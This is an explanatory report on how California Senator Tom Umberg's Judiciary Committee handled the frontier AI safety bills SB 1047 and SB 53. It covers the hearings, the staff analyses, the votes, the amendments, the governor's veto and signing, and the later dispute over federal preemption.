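# Tom Umberg and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's Handling of AI Bills

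## Who is Tom Umberg, and what power did he have over AI bills?

Thomas Umberg, a lawyer and Democrat from Orange County, south of Los Angeles, has served in the California State Senate since 2018 and has chaired its Judiciary Committee since 2021. The committee deals mainly with civil law and the courts, but many of the state's bills on artificial intelligence have passed through it, including the two best-known attempts to regulate frontier models.

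A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, trained with very large amounts of computing power. Because the term is relative, a bill on frontier models has to set its own threshold. Legislators usually base it on the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic calculations.

Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to adopt safety protocols, assess risks, undergo independent audits and report safety incidents, according to *California's Approach to AI Governance*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center. Both houses passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. When Wiener's 2025 bill, SB 53, reached Umberg's committee, it consisted of whistleblower protections and a plan for a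 public computing cluster, according to staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). Newsom signed a broader version that September.

### Career and present position

Umberg's background is in prosecution and litigation. He served as an Army officer and military prosecutor, stayed in the Reserve and retired as a colonel. On active duty in 2009, he led the American military's effort against corruption in the Afghan army and police, according to his caucus biography, California Senate Democrats' *Senator Tom Umberg*. He was also an assistant US attorney in Orange County, where he tried white-collar, civil rights and gang cases. JoinCalifornia's *Tom Umberg*, an entry in an archive of state elections, lists him in that job from 1987 to 1990.

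He left that job for politics and won a seat in the Assembly, the legislature's lower house, in 1990. He served until 1994, when he ran for state attorney general and lost, and returned for one more term from 2004 to 2006. From 1997 to 2000, he was deputy director of the White House drug policy office under President Clinton, responsible for interdiction abroad and international drug policy. He was also a partner at the law firm Morrison & Foerster and later a founding partner of Umberg Zipser.

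Umberg first chaired the Senate's elections committee. His move to Judiciary in 2021 came with a voting seat on the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts. California Courts' *Senator Thomas J. Umberg* lists his membership as 2021 to 2026, and his last term ended on December 4, 2026.

Umberg is also leaving the Senate. State law limits senators of his generation to two terms, and his second ends on December 7, 2026, according to BallotReady's *Tom Umberg*. In *October Newsletter* (2026), Umberg told constituents in early November that his office was preparing to hand over to a successor. That month voters elected him to the State Board of Equalization, which oversees the property tax system, as CBS News' *California voters to decide on Board of Equalization members* (2026) explains. The secretary of state has until December 11 to certify the results, according to CalMatters'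 *Live California election results* (2026), and the new term starts on January 4, 2027. The Senate's leader, Monique Limón, appears not to have announced who will chair Judiciary next.

### How a Senate bill becomes law

The senator who introduces a bill is its author and is responsible throughout for presenting it, negotiating over it, and deciding which amendments to accept. The Senate Rules Committee refers the bill to one or more policy committees based on its subject. Committee staff then write an analysis covering existing law, what the bill would change, the problems they see, supporters' and opponents' arguments, and often recommended amendments. Anyone who wants a letter to count in Judiciary's analysis has to send it by noon on the Tuesday a week before the hearing.

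At the hearing, the author presents the bill, witnesses speak for and against it, and members question them and vote. If the bill would cost the state money, it then goes to the Appropriations Committee. The full Senate votes after that, and a bill that passes goes through committees and a floor vote in the Assembly. If the Assembly changes the text, the Senate has to accept the changes in a concurrence vote before the bill can go to the governor, who signs or vetoes it.

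Bills can move through the early stages quickly. The tracking service LegiPlex records one Senate bill, unrelated to AI, that went to Judiciary and Appropriations on January 5, 2026. Judiciary passed it 11 to 2 on January 13. A week later Appropriations put it on the suspense file, where it holds costly bills until it decides on them together, and on January 22 the committee released the bill 5 to 2. Many bills die on the suspense file, and a policy committee chair such as Umberg has no special say over which ones.

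Umberg's committee saw AI bills in two waves each year. Senators' own bills came in spring, and bills that began in the Assembly arrived a couple of months later, in early summer.

### Why AI bills came to Judiciary

Before 2026 the Senate had no standing committee for digital technology, so it assigned AI bills to committees by legal subject, and a great many went to Judiciary. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Welcome to the Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* lists its jurisdiction, which includes amendments to the Civil Code, the Code of Civil Procedure and the Evidence Code, and bills on the courts, privacy and consumer protection. An AI bill is likely to involve at least one of these, because it may determine who pays when a system injures someone, limit what a company does with personal data, or let the attorney general or a private citizen sue.

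Two AI bills from 2025 show the connection, since both concerned fault and damages. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a bill that offered civil immunity for harm from an AI model if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified the model. The committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) describes a bill that would stop a defendant from arguing that the AI had caused the harm autonomously.

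AI was still a small part of the committee's work. The Senate referred 380 measures to it in 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *2025 Legislative Bill Summaries* (2025), and these included bills on roosters, gift certificates and jury selection as well as companion chatbots and automated decision systems. Five staff lawyers handled all of them. The analyses of SB 813, AB 316 and SB 53 all carry the initials CK, which match those of Christian Kurpiewski, then the committee's deputy chief counsel, so one staff lawyer probably did much of the detailed thinking on AI. Umberg's name heads every analysis as a formality because he was chair. Criticism in an analysis is evidence of what staff thought, and only Umberg's own words or votes can show that he agreed.

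### What the chair controls

The chair's formal powers are mostly over scheduling. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, a newer sister committee, adopted *Committee Rules* for the 2025–26 session that let the chair set the date for hearing each bill and arrange the calendar. Judiciary's practice was probably similar. Ballotpedia's *Rules Committee, California Senate* includes the same power in its summary of committee rules. Since a committee cannot act on a bill outside a meeting, the chair can prevent a vote on a bill by never scheduling it.

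Control of the calendar also gives the chair power over amendments. An author who wants to change a bill must submit the new text two weeks before the hearing, and only the chair can waive that deadline. If the author brings substantive changes to the hearing, the bill is normally reprinted and must wait for another date, although the chair can make an exception in an extraordinary case. A week's delay can matter a great deal to an author when legislative deadlines are near.

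During hearings, the chair decides the order of argument, lets members ask questions and keeps the hearing moving, which matters when the agenda is long. Umberg said at the start of the April 21, 2026 session that there were 44 bills, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2026). When the committee takes up one of the chair's own bills, the vice chair presides.

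The rules cover much less of what happens before the hearing, when a chair can do the most to change a bill. Staff tell the author's office what concerns them and propose amendments. If the author refuses, every committee member will receive a critical analysis of the bill, and the chair may not vote for it. Most authors would rather agree on changes. In a 2024 interview with Government Technology, *State Government Steps Up to Regulate AI, Filling Federal Void*, Umberg said he asked academics and AI companies large and small for information and suggestions every day, and knew that they often had their own interests to protect. He gave much of the credit to his staff.

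His vote, however, counted the same as any other member's. Under the sister committee's rules, a bill needs a majority of the whole membership to pass, however many attend. That means seven votes on the 13-member Judiciary Committee of 2025 and six on the 11-member committee of 2024. An absence or abstention therefore hurts a bill as much as a no vote. A majority of those present and voting can adopt amendments, so in principle a committee can rewrite a bill against its author's wishes. Wiener himself was a member in 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Agenda* (2025) for April 8, the day it heard SB 53, lists him.

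Umberg also could not choose which bills came to him or ensure that changes he had won would last. The Appropriations Committee, the full Senate and the Assembly could each undo his committee's work.

### The "gatekeeper" label

Politico's California Playbook newsletter of April 15, 2024 called Umberg the state's "chief gatekeeper" for AI rules, a title that has followed him since. His committee heard SB 1047 that month. The public broadcaster KQED had him on a politics program the same week as the newsletter, and KQED's *Meet the O.C. State Senator Guiding California's AI Regulations* introduced him more modestly as "a gatekeeper" because he chaired Judiciary. Government Technology repeated Politico's phrase when introducing its own interview with him. Some later accounts call him the "Chief Gatekeeper of AI", a grander title than Politico gave him.

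It is fair to call Umberg a gatekeeper for AI bills, but the word fits any committee chair in Sacramento. The San Diego Regional Chamber of Commerce's *New State Senate Committee Assignments* applies it to all of them because they can advance or halt legislation. There is a decent case for calling him the Senate's "chief" gatekeeper in 2024 and 2025, because so many AI bills raised questions of liability, privacy or enforcement and had to pass the Judiciary Committee. The case is weak outside the Senate. As chair, Umberg could stop a bill alone, or nearly so, but he had no control over the Assembly's committees and could not make a bill law. SB 1047 passed his committee and both houses, and the governor then vetoed it.

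By 2026 the title no longer fit, even inside the Senate. Bloomberg Government's *New California Senate Leader Limón Spotlights Data Protection* (2025) reported that Limón set up a separate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee within weeks of becoming leader in November 2025. The committee, chaired by Christopher Cabaldon, began work in February. Its welcome page explicitly lists artificial intelligence in its jurisdiction, which Judiciary's page never did. Its *Agenda* (2026) for April 13 lists Umberg as an ordinary member and Kurpiewski, his former deputy chief counsel, as staff director.

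Judiciary still handled some AI bills. SB 1146, a bill on AI in health product advertising, passed the new committee on April 7 and Judiciary on April 15 before going to Appropriations, according to AI Law Wiki's *California AI Bills Committee April 22 2026* (2026). But the same roundup includes a bill that cleared the Labor Committee and the new committee and then went to Appropriations, apparently without going through Judiciary. The new committee, chaired by Cabaldon, also scheduled a hearing on AI threats for October 21, 2026, with papers on frontier AI safety among the background reading, according to its *Hearings* page.

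## What did Umberg and his committee do with SB 1047 in 2024?

On February 21, 2024, six weeks before his committee heard SB 1047, Umberg spoke at a hearing on the use of AI in the public sector, held by the Senate's Governmental Organization Committee and a budget subcommittee. He had asked to take part. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024), he said that his own committee had jurisdiction over AI legislation "for the most part" and joked that he was, fortunately, an expert. He listed legal questions about intellectual property, namely how copyright, patent and trademark law apply to AI creations and who owns what a generative system produces. He also wanted legislators and businesses to understand the technology's risks before embracing its benefits.

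Wiener had introduced SB 1047 two weeks earlier, and it had gone to Judiciary on February 14, according to the action history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Umberg didn't mention the bill or the catastrophic dangers it addressed.

### The bill the committee heard

The version before the committee on April 2 applied to "covered models", mainly those trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same figure as its reporting threshold. Wiener said that the largest models so far had probably used about a tenth of that. A second test covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much computing power in 2024, so a developer could not escape the law simply by training more efficiently. These details come from the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis,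 *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024).

Before training a covered model, a developer had to work out whether it could make a "positive safety determination". That meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. A capability was hazardous if someone could use it to cause one of these harms, and the harm would be significantly harder to cause without such a model:

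- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a human
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity

A developer that could make the determination certified it, under penalty of perjury, to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. A developer that could not make it could still train the model, but first had to protect the model against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut down every copy in its control, and adopt a detailed safety protocol. After training, the developer tested the model and tried again to make the determination. If it still could not, it could release the model only with reasonable safeguards, and not at all if an unreasonable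 risk remained that someone would use the model to cause one of the listed harms.

The attorney general could sue violators. Civil penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The bill also protected whistleblowers, required cloud companies to check the identity of customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research.

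### What the staff thought

The 38-page staff analysis sided with Wiener against the opponents' two most sweeping objections. A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill put developers in a "catch-22", because they had to declare a model safe before training it but needed to train it to find out. Staff replied that the bill required developers only to decide whether they could make that declaration. Staff expected that most could not do so before training, but those developers could still train their models with the safeguards in place.

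The other objection came from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which described the dangers as nightmare scenarios with "no basis in reality". Staff contrasted this with a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed. They also quoted endorsements of the bill from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in the field, and noted that seven leading companies had already promised the White House to test their models before release. This was a good answer to the charge that the risks were imaginary, but weaker support for the bill's threshold, which rested on an expectation about models nobody had yet built.

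Staff were more critical of the drafting. They asked who would decide which benchmarks count as "commonly used" when comparing a new model with one trained using 10^26 operations. They called the developers' obligations "arguably overly vague", partly because the word "reasonable" appeared in so many definitions and standards. For example, developers had to follow "covered guidance", which included industry best practices and standards generally recognized by experts, but the bill didn't list them. Wiener had told staff that he left this open on purpose because the field was changing, but he agreed to keep working on it.

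The committee staff's main suggestion was stronger oversight. The bill left developers to arrange audits, using outside auditors "as appropriate". Staff suggested authorizing or requiring audits by the government or accredited third parties. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, had also proposed this.

### Umberg's opening and the other senators' doubts

Umberg opened the April 2 hearing on the bill by calling it "among the most important bills" of the year, according to the transcript in CalMatters. He said whatever California did would set the rules for the United States and perhaps beyond, and admitted this might sound like hubris. He described a tension between encouraging AI entrepreneurs and protecting people from harm. People had asked him to allow more testimony, but he kept to the usual two witnesses on each side, explaining that this was the first stage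 of a long process and the bill was still a work in progress. He said he expected the bill to pass.

Wiener accepted a few small amendments at the start. One removed the words "in 2024" from the main computing threshold, a drafting error that might have suggested the threshold covered only models trained that year. Another replaced the bill's definition of AI with one that the committee wanted to use across several bills. The last added co-authors, who by mid-April included Senator Henry Stern, a member of Umberg's committee.

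Senator Dave Min, a Democrat with a background in banking law, doubted that the state could carry out the bill well. He said California paid its bank regulators less than the federal government did, and nobody was pleased with how they had handled the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. He worried that a weak state regime would become a formality for companies and an argument against stricter federal rules. He advised Wiener to narrow the bill to what the state could do well, but said he would vote for it. Wiener answered that the bill would demand much less of regulators than banking does, because it required no licensing and no government approval before training or release. He added that Congress could override it at any time.

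Senator Roger Niello, a Republican, had a different concern, that rules in one state could not prevent the harms if the other 49 states and the rest of the world did nothing. He told Wiener, "I haven't gotten to yes yet," but he would not vote no because he respected the effort and thought California might guide others.

### Umberg's eight points

Umberg spoke last among the senators because he had to leave and wanted his concerns on the record. He had already discussed several of those concerns privately with Wiener.

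Umberg first objected that everything in the bill would take effect on January 1, 2025. He did not believe the state could be ready by then, given its budget and its own technology, and he called a phased start critical. Wiener was open to phasing in some parts of the bill but wanted the safety testing to begin very quickly.

Umberg then said he found the bill "a bit vague" about which models it covered and what guidance their developers had to follow. He had also heard that FLOP would soon be an outdated metric, and he suggested letting the Frontier Model Division change the threshold. Wiener pointed to the second test, which was based on performance, and defended some vagueness, saying "if we're too precise, then we lock ourselves in." He had not considered giving the division that power, but thought the idea was worth discussing.

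Umberg then asked Wiener some questions, as he put it, lawyer to lawyer. The bill let the attorney general sue on "reasonable cause" to believe that someone was breaking the law. Umberg asked whether that meant probable cause, reasonable suspicion or something else, since those two are defined legal terms and, in his view, "reasonable cause" was not. Wiener agreed that he would have to define the term or take it out.

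Umberg spent longer on joint and several liability, under which any one of several wrongdoers can be made to pay the whole amount. He asked whether a $10 million company should answer for the failure of a $100 billion company that no longer existed. He then imagined a U.S. firm that was 1 percent at fault and an overseas firm that was 99 percent at fault. For $500 million in damage, the figure in the bill, the U.S. firm would owe $5 million if each firm paid only its own share. Under joint and several liability, it could owe all $500 million and would have to try to recover $495 million from the overseas firm.

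Wiener replied that a company should not escape because a jury had put most of the blame on someone abroad, but he offered to add protections against extreme results. The example went further than the clause, which covered the "apportionment of penalties" rather than damages. Under that clause, a firm 1 percent at fault for a first violation involving a $100 million model could have owed up to $10 million, compared with $100,000 if it paid only its share.

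Two provisions on mistakes also conflicted. One protected a developer that made a good-faith error in judging its model safe, provided it reported the error in time and stopped operating the model until it complied with the safety requirements. Under the other, relying on an "unreasonable" determination did not excuse a developer from its duties. Umberg could not tell which would apply to an honest mistake, and Wiener agreed that the two needed to be reconciled.

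Two of Umberg's concerns were about the courts. The bill had the Frontier Model Division draft model jury instructions, a job that normally belongs to the Judicial Council, on which Umberg sat. Wiener said he would not want to intrude on the council's role. Umberg also noted that the bill did not provide for punitive damages, which he said would be unavailable for violations of this kind unless the legislature wrote them in. Wiener thought any appropriate remedy should be allowed and offered to work on it. Adding punitive damages would have made the bill harsher for developers, so Umberg was not just repeating the industry's complaints.

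The only real disagreement was over the last point, about startups. Umberg said he had received only two letters against the bill but "a bazillion phone calls", and he asked an opponent, the witness from Chamber of Progress, to explain how the bill favored large companies. She replied that it regulated new models but not derivatives of existing ones, which would protect companies already in the market. She added that computing power was improving so quickly that new entrants might reach the threshold within a couple of years. Umberg called this a legitimate concern and asked opponents to send him actual wording, not just a concept.

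He then said that Wiener had committed to resolving all of these issues. Wiener agreed except on the point about startups, saying "we fundamentally disagree with that assertion" and that he was not promising amendments based on it. He added that the argument came from the big technology companies, while many startups supported the bill.

Umberg's list overlapped only partly with the staff analysis. Staff had also criticized the bill's vague coverage and described its conflicting provisions on mistakes. They had not objected to the start date, the phrase "reasonable cause", the jury instructions or the lack of punitive damages. Umberg did not take up their suggestion of independent audits.

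### The vote

Umberg left the room after his questions, and the vice chair, Scott Wilk, presided over the vote, which was 8–0. Wilk announced that the bill had enough votes and left the roll open for Umberg, who added his vote later.

The final vote was 9–0, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Committee Roll Calls* (2024). Umberg, Ben Allen, Angelique Ashby, Anna Caballero, María Elena Durazo, John Laird, Min, Stern and Aisha Wahab voted aye. These nine were all of the committee's Democrats, according to the party breakdown in Plural Policy's *Vote on SB 1047* (2024). The two Republicans, Wilk and Niello, did not vote. The bill needed six votes, so it would have passed without Umberg's, but he voted for it with most of his concerns unresolved.

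### What became of the eight points

Wiener amended the bill again on April 16, two weeks after the hearing. The amended text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), dealt with five of Umberg's points and part of a sixth. The bill changed further in the Assembly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), written by staff, describes the bill as it stood in June.

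| Umberg's point | Change to the bill | When |
|---|---|---|
| Phased start | A new audit requirement would begin in 2028, but the main safety duties had no similar delay | June |
| Vague coverage and aging threshold | A shorter definition of the guidance developers had to follow; later, power for the division to update the computing threshold from 2027 | April 16 and June |
| "Reasonable cause" | Phrase removed; the attorney general could sue on finding a violation | April 16 |
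| Joint and several liability | General clause removed, but a narrower one kept for affiliated companies structured to avoid liability | April 16 |
| Good-faith mistakes | A properly reported honest error no longer counted as unreasonable; later, the whole exemption removed | April 16 and June |
| Jury instructions | The division would still draft them, but the Judicial Council could decide whether to adopt them | April 16 |
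| Punitive damages | Added | April 16 |
| Startups | Newly trained models covered only if the computing power cost more than $100 million | June |

The Assembly summary still includes "reasonable cause" and general joint and several liability. Both passages are almost identical to those in the Senate staff's summary from before the April changes, so they are probably left over from it.

The $100 million minimum largely addressed the worry that cheaper computing would bring startups under the law, though Wiener had rejected the premise in April. The minimum did not apply to companies that fine-tuned, or further trained, an existing covered model. The June version covered those companies if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. By Wiener's estimate of training costs, that would have cost roughly $30 million or more, still beyond most startups.

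It is harder to establish how much of this was Umberg's doing. FastDemocracy lists the April 16 changes only as "author's amendments", which means Wiener offered them but not necessarily that he thought of them. The timing and the close match with Umberg's questions make his influence very likely. The evidence is strongest for "reasonable cause", because Wiener said at the hearing that Umberg had pointed out the problem and was right. It is also strong for punitive damages, since the bill's opponents had no reason to ask for them.

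The case for Umberg's influence is weaker for the June changes. Assembly staff presented the power to update the threshold, the removal of the exemption and the third-party audits as their own committee's amendments. Umberg had suggested the power to update the threshold in April, and his staff had suggested audits, but the Assembly committee could easily have reached the same ideas independently. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, credited a further round of changes in August to talks with industry, academic and open-source groups.

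### Floor votes and veto

The full Senate passed the bill 32–1 on May 21. The Assembly passed an amended version on August 28, and the Senate accepted the changes 30–9 the next day. Umberg probably voted for it both times, since he had voted for it in committee and only one senator voted against it in May, but the totals do not show how individual senators voted.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He said it could give the public a "false sense of security" because it targeted only the largest and most expensive models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that he also objected to the bill's strict standards for even the most basic functions of a large system, and wanted a future bill to focus on AI used in high-risk settings.

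The trade associations had made much the same argument to Umberg's committee in April, saying the bill wrongly equated a model's size with its risk. Umberg, in his questions, sought a threshold that could keep up with the technology, but he did not challenge the idea of regulating models by the computing power used to train them. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of massive corporations. Umberg appears to have made no public comment on it.

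## What did the committee approve when it passed SB 53 in 2025?

Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, just over three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The version that reached Umberg's committee revived the earlier bill's whistleblower protections and its plan for CalCompute. The committee passed it unanimously on April 8, apparently without discussion. The best-known parts of the law, which require large developers to publish their safety plans and report dangerous incidents, were added in the Assembly three months later, and Umberg's committee never voted on them.

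### The bill in April

The whistleblower rules covered companies that had used computing power costing at least $100 million to train a foundation model, a general-purpose model built on a broad range of data. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the March 27 text barred these companies from silencing or punishing employees who reported a "critical risk" or misleading company statements about managing one. The bill protected employees who went to the attorney general, federal authorities or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not those who went to the press.

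The bill defined a critical risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model would lead to the death or serious injury of more than 100 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from one of four sources: a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack; a model acting largely on its own in a way that would be a crime if a human did it; or a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

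Under SB 53, employees needed "reasonable cause" to believe what they reported. California's general whistleblower law already used that wording in the same way. Umberg had objected to the phrase in SB 1047, where it instead set the standard for lawsuits by the attorney general.

That general law protects people who report violations of the law. The bill's sponsors, the advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, argued that AI workers needed more protection. Because so few rules applied to AI companies, they said, an employee might see something very dangerous but perfectly legal and would have no protection for reporting it.

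Companies also had to set up a channel for anonymous internal reports, which employees could use if they had only a good-faith belief that the company's activities posed a critical risk. The company had to update the employee every month on its investigation and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing.

An employee who sued over retaliation had to show that their report had probably contributed to the company's action. The company then had to prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. A court could order the company to stop retaliating, and an appeal would not suspend the order.

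The CalCompute part of the bill set up a 14-member consortium to write a plan for a public computing cluster, covering its cost, management and users. The consortium was to deliver the plan by January 1, 2027, and then dissolve. All of this depended on the legislature providing money.

### What the staff and Umberg said

The staff analysis was clearly favorable and 12 pages long, compared with 38 for SB 1047. Staff called whistleblower protections an "essential safety valve" because AI companies know far more about their models than regulators do, and most public bodies lack the expertise to judge the models without insiders' help. On CalCompute, staff quoted a Washington Post report that Meta aimed to buy 350,000 specialized AI chips, while Stanford's language-processing group had 68.

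Staff recommended no amendments. In 2024 they had complained about how often SB 1047 used the word "reasonable", but they did not object to SB 53's "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. That standard mattered much less because companies did not have to meet it before training or releasing a model. The committee had also received no letters of opposition by its deadline, and 16 organizations had written in support.

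The bill had no opponents, so it went on the consent calendar, a list of uncontroversial bills that a committee passes together without hearing testimony. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Consent Calendar* (2025) for April 8 lists eight bills, including one on commercial fishing and one by Umberg on court fees for veterans. Umberg read the list aloud at the start of the hearing, and the CalMatters transcript gives his words on SB 53 as "Number 17, SB53, by Senator Wiener."

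Umberg probably said nothing more about SB 53 that day. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) lists the hearings where legislators discussed the bill, but does not include Senate Judiciary's. A year earlier, Umberg had questioned Wiener on eight points.

### The Senate votes

The committee passed the bill by a vote of 13–0. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists all 13 senators, including Umberg and Wiener, the bill's author. Roger Niello, the Republican who had withheld his vote on SB 1047, voted for SB 53.

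The Appropriations Committee put the bill on its suspense file on April 21 and released it on May 23 with some changes, including one that extended the ban on silencing employees to contracts as well as company policies. The full Senate passed the bill 37–0 on May 28, and Umberg and Wiener again voted in favor.

Umberg's two votes are weak evidence of his views on regulating frontier models. Nobody had yet voted against the bill, and it did not require developers to test a model, publish anything about its safety or take any precaution before releasing it.

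### The working group's report

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had asked a group of experts to recommend policy on frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Jennifer Tour Chayes, the dean of computing at UC Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published its final report on June 17, 2025. According to *What They Are Saying*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the report proposed an approach it summed up as "trust, but verify" and did not endorse any particular bill.

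The experts wanted companies to disclose the risks their models posed, explain how they were addressing them, and publish the results of pre-release tests. They recommended combining mandatory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. They also suggested protecting whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law, which SB 53 already did, and updating any legal threshold as the technology changes.

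Wiener said in July that he had made clear earlier in the year he was waiting for this report. Umberg's committee may therefore have known in April that the bill could grow, but the staff analysis does not mention the working group or any planned additions.

### How the bill grew and shrank in the Assembly

Wiener added the new duties on July 8. The Assembly's privacy committee, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, strengthened them the following week. Later amendments removed or softened many of them. The table draws on two staff analyses from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, both titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), one for its July 16 hearing and the other for September 11.

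| Version | Added | Removed or narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| July 8 | Published safety protocols; a public report with each new model; incident reports to the attorney general within 15 days; civil penalties of an unspecified amount | Covered developers now identified by training computation, more than 10^26 operations, instead of its cost |
| July 17 | Independent audits from 2030; 24-hour reports of imminent threats; disclosure of the point at which a model's abilities become dangerous | Only companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue covered |
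| September 2 | | Audits removed |
| By September 5 | A ban on new local rules covering the same risks; some duties for smaller frontier developers | Fullest duties only for companies with over $500 million in revenue; maximum penalty cut from $10 million to $1 million; risk assessments of models used internally kept confidential |

The September 5 version also renamed the safety protocols "frontier AI frameworks" and directed incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general remained responsible for enforcement.

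Wiener presented the new version on July 16 and said, "This is a transparency Bill, not a liability Bill." It required a company to publish a safety plan and follow it, but did not prescribe what the plan should require. The bill created no new liability for harm caused by a model, so it avoided most of the questions about fault and damages that Umberg had asked about SB 1047.

Opposition appeared at this stage. In CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a lobbyist for the California Chamber of Commerce argued that a developer's size was a poor guide to how risky its models were, and said her members were "heavily concerned" about audits. Chamber of Progress supported CalCompute but opposed the rest of the bill. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, who voted for the bill, complained that the committee had about a week to absorb the changes,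 and said she thought the 53-page staff analysis was a record.

The Assembly also changed the whistleblower rules that Umberg's committee had approved. In April, the rules covered any employee of a large developer. The July version added contractors, but the final version left them out and protected only employees whose job involved assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This law would no longer protect an engineer with other duties who discovered a danger. Covered employees now needed reasonable cause to believe there was a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, or that the company had broken the new disclosure rules.

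The new text broadened the definition of the danger by lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. It also narrowed the definition by counting a cyberattack only if the model carried it out with no meaningful human oversight. The April text had listed "a cyberattack" without that condition.

### Why the bill never returned to Umberg's committee

On September 8, the Assembly sent SB 53 back to the privacy committee. In CalMatters' transcript of the September 11 hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Bauer-Kahan explained that the bill had returned because members had "substantially amended" it on the floor since July. The committee approved it again, 12–1.

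LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows the bill going straight from the Assembly to a concurrence vote of the full Senate, without a second Senate committee hearing. The Assembly Judiciary Committee had also passed only the smaller bill, voting 12–0 on July 1, a week before Wiener added the new duties. So neither judiciary committee voted on the safety frameworks, the incident reports or the penalties. Umberg and his colleagues could only accept or reject the Assembly's changes as a whole on the Senate floor.

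The Assembly passed the bill 59–7 on September 12, and the Senate concurred 29–8 the next day, with three senators not voting. Umberg probably voted for it, as he had twice that spring, but the totals do not show how individual senators voted. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

### The law in late 2026

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and appears to still be in force. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection scheduled a hearing for October 27 on how the law was working, according to its *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025*.

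Official figures are not yet available. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish annual anonymized summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. The Department of Technology has until that date to recommend whether to update the law's definitions. This partly addresses Umberg's 2024 concern that a computing threshold would soon be out of date, but the department can only advise, so changing the threshold would take another bill.

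### Umberg on federal preemption

Within weeks of its signing, the law faced a possible federal challenge when a draft executive order against state AI laws leaked in November 2025. An attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI had failed that summer, and another failed in December, according to LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*.

Before Trump signed the planned order, Umberg attacked it in an undated press release from his office, *Senator Umberg Statement on Trump Executive Order to Block State AI Laws*. He wrote almost entirely about children and "unregulated, unsafe AI chatbots", and he did not mention SB 53 or frontier models. His main complaint was that the order would remove state protections without replacing them with federal ones, which he called "a dereliction of duty". He noted that two Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida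 and Greg Abbott of Texas, had also seen a need for safeguards for children.

He returned to the subject on December 8, 2025, at a hearing on AI and copyright that his committee and Bauer-Kahan's held jointly at Stanford. Trump had announced his plans for the order hours earlier, according to the Daily Journal's *Umberg pooh-poohs Trump plan to limit state AI oversight* (2025). Umberg said a single federal standard would be better, but told the audience "That's not going to happen."

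He said many people had urged him to do nothing because California's rules would become the national standard. "Well, that's like catnip for me," he replied, according to the CalMatters transcript. He had run for office to see his ideas put into practice as widely as possible. He had also said in 2024, when discussing SB 1047, that he expected California to set the rules for the country. His reply complicates his stated preference for a federal standard, since he plainly enjoyed the prospect of California setting the national one.

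Trump signed the AI executive order on December 11. The office of Congresswoman Doris Matsui, a California Democrat who opposed the order, said in *Matsui Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025) that it threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal broadband funding. GovTech reported that Wiener thought the order's new AI Litigation Task Force might target SB 53. He told Axios, in *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025), that if the administration tried to enforce the order, "we will see them in court."

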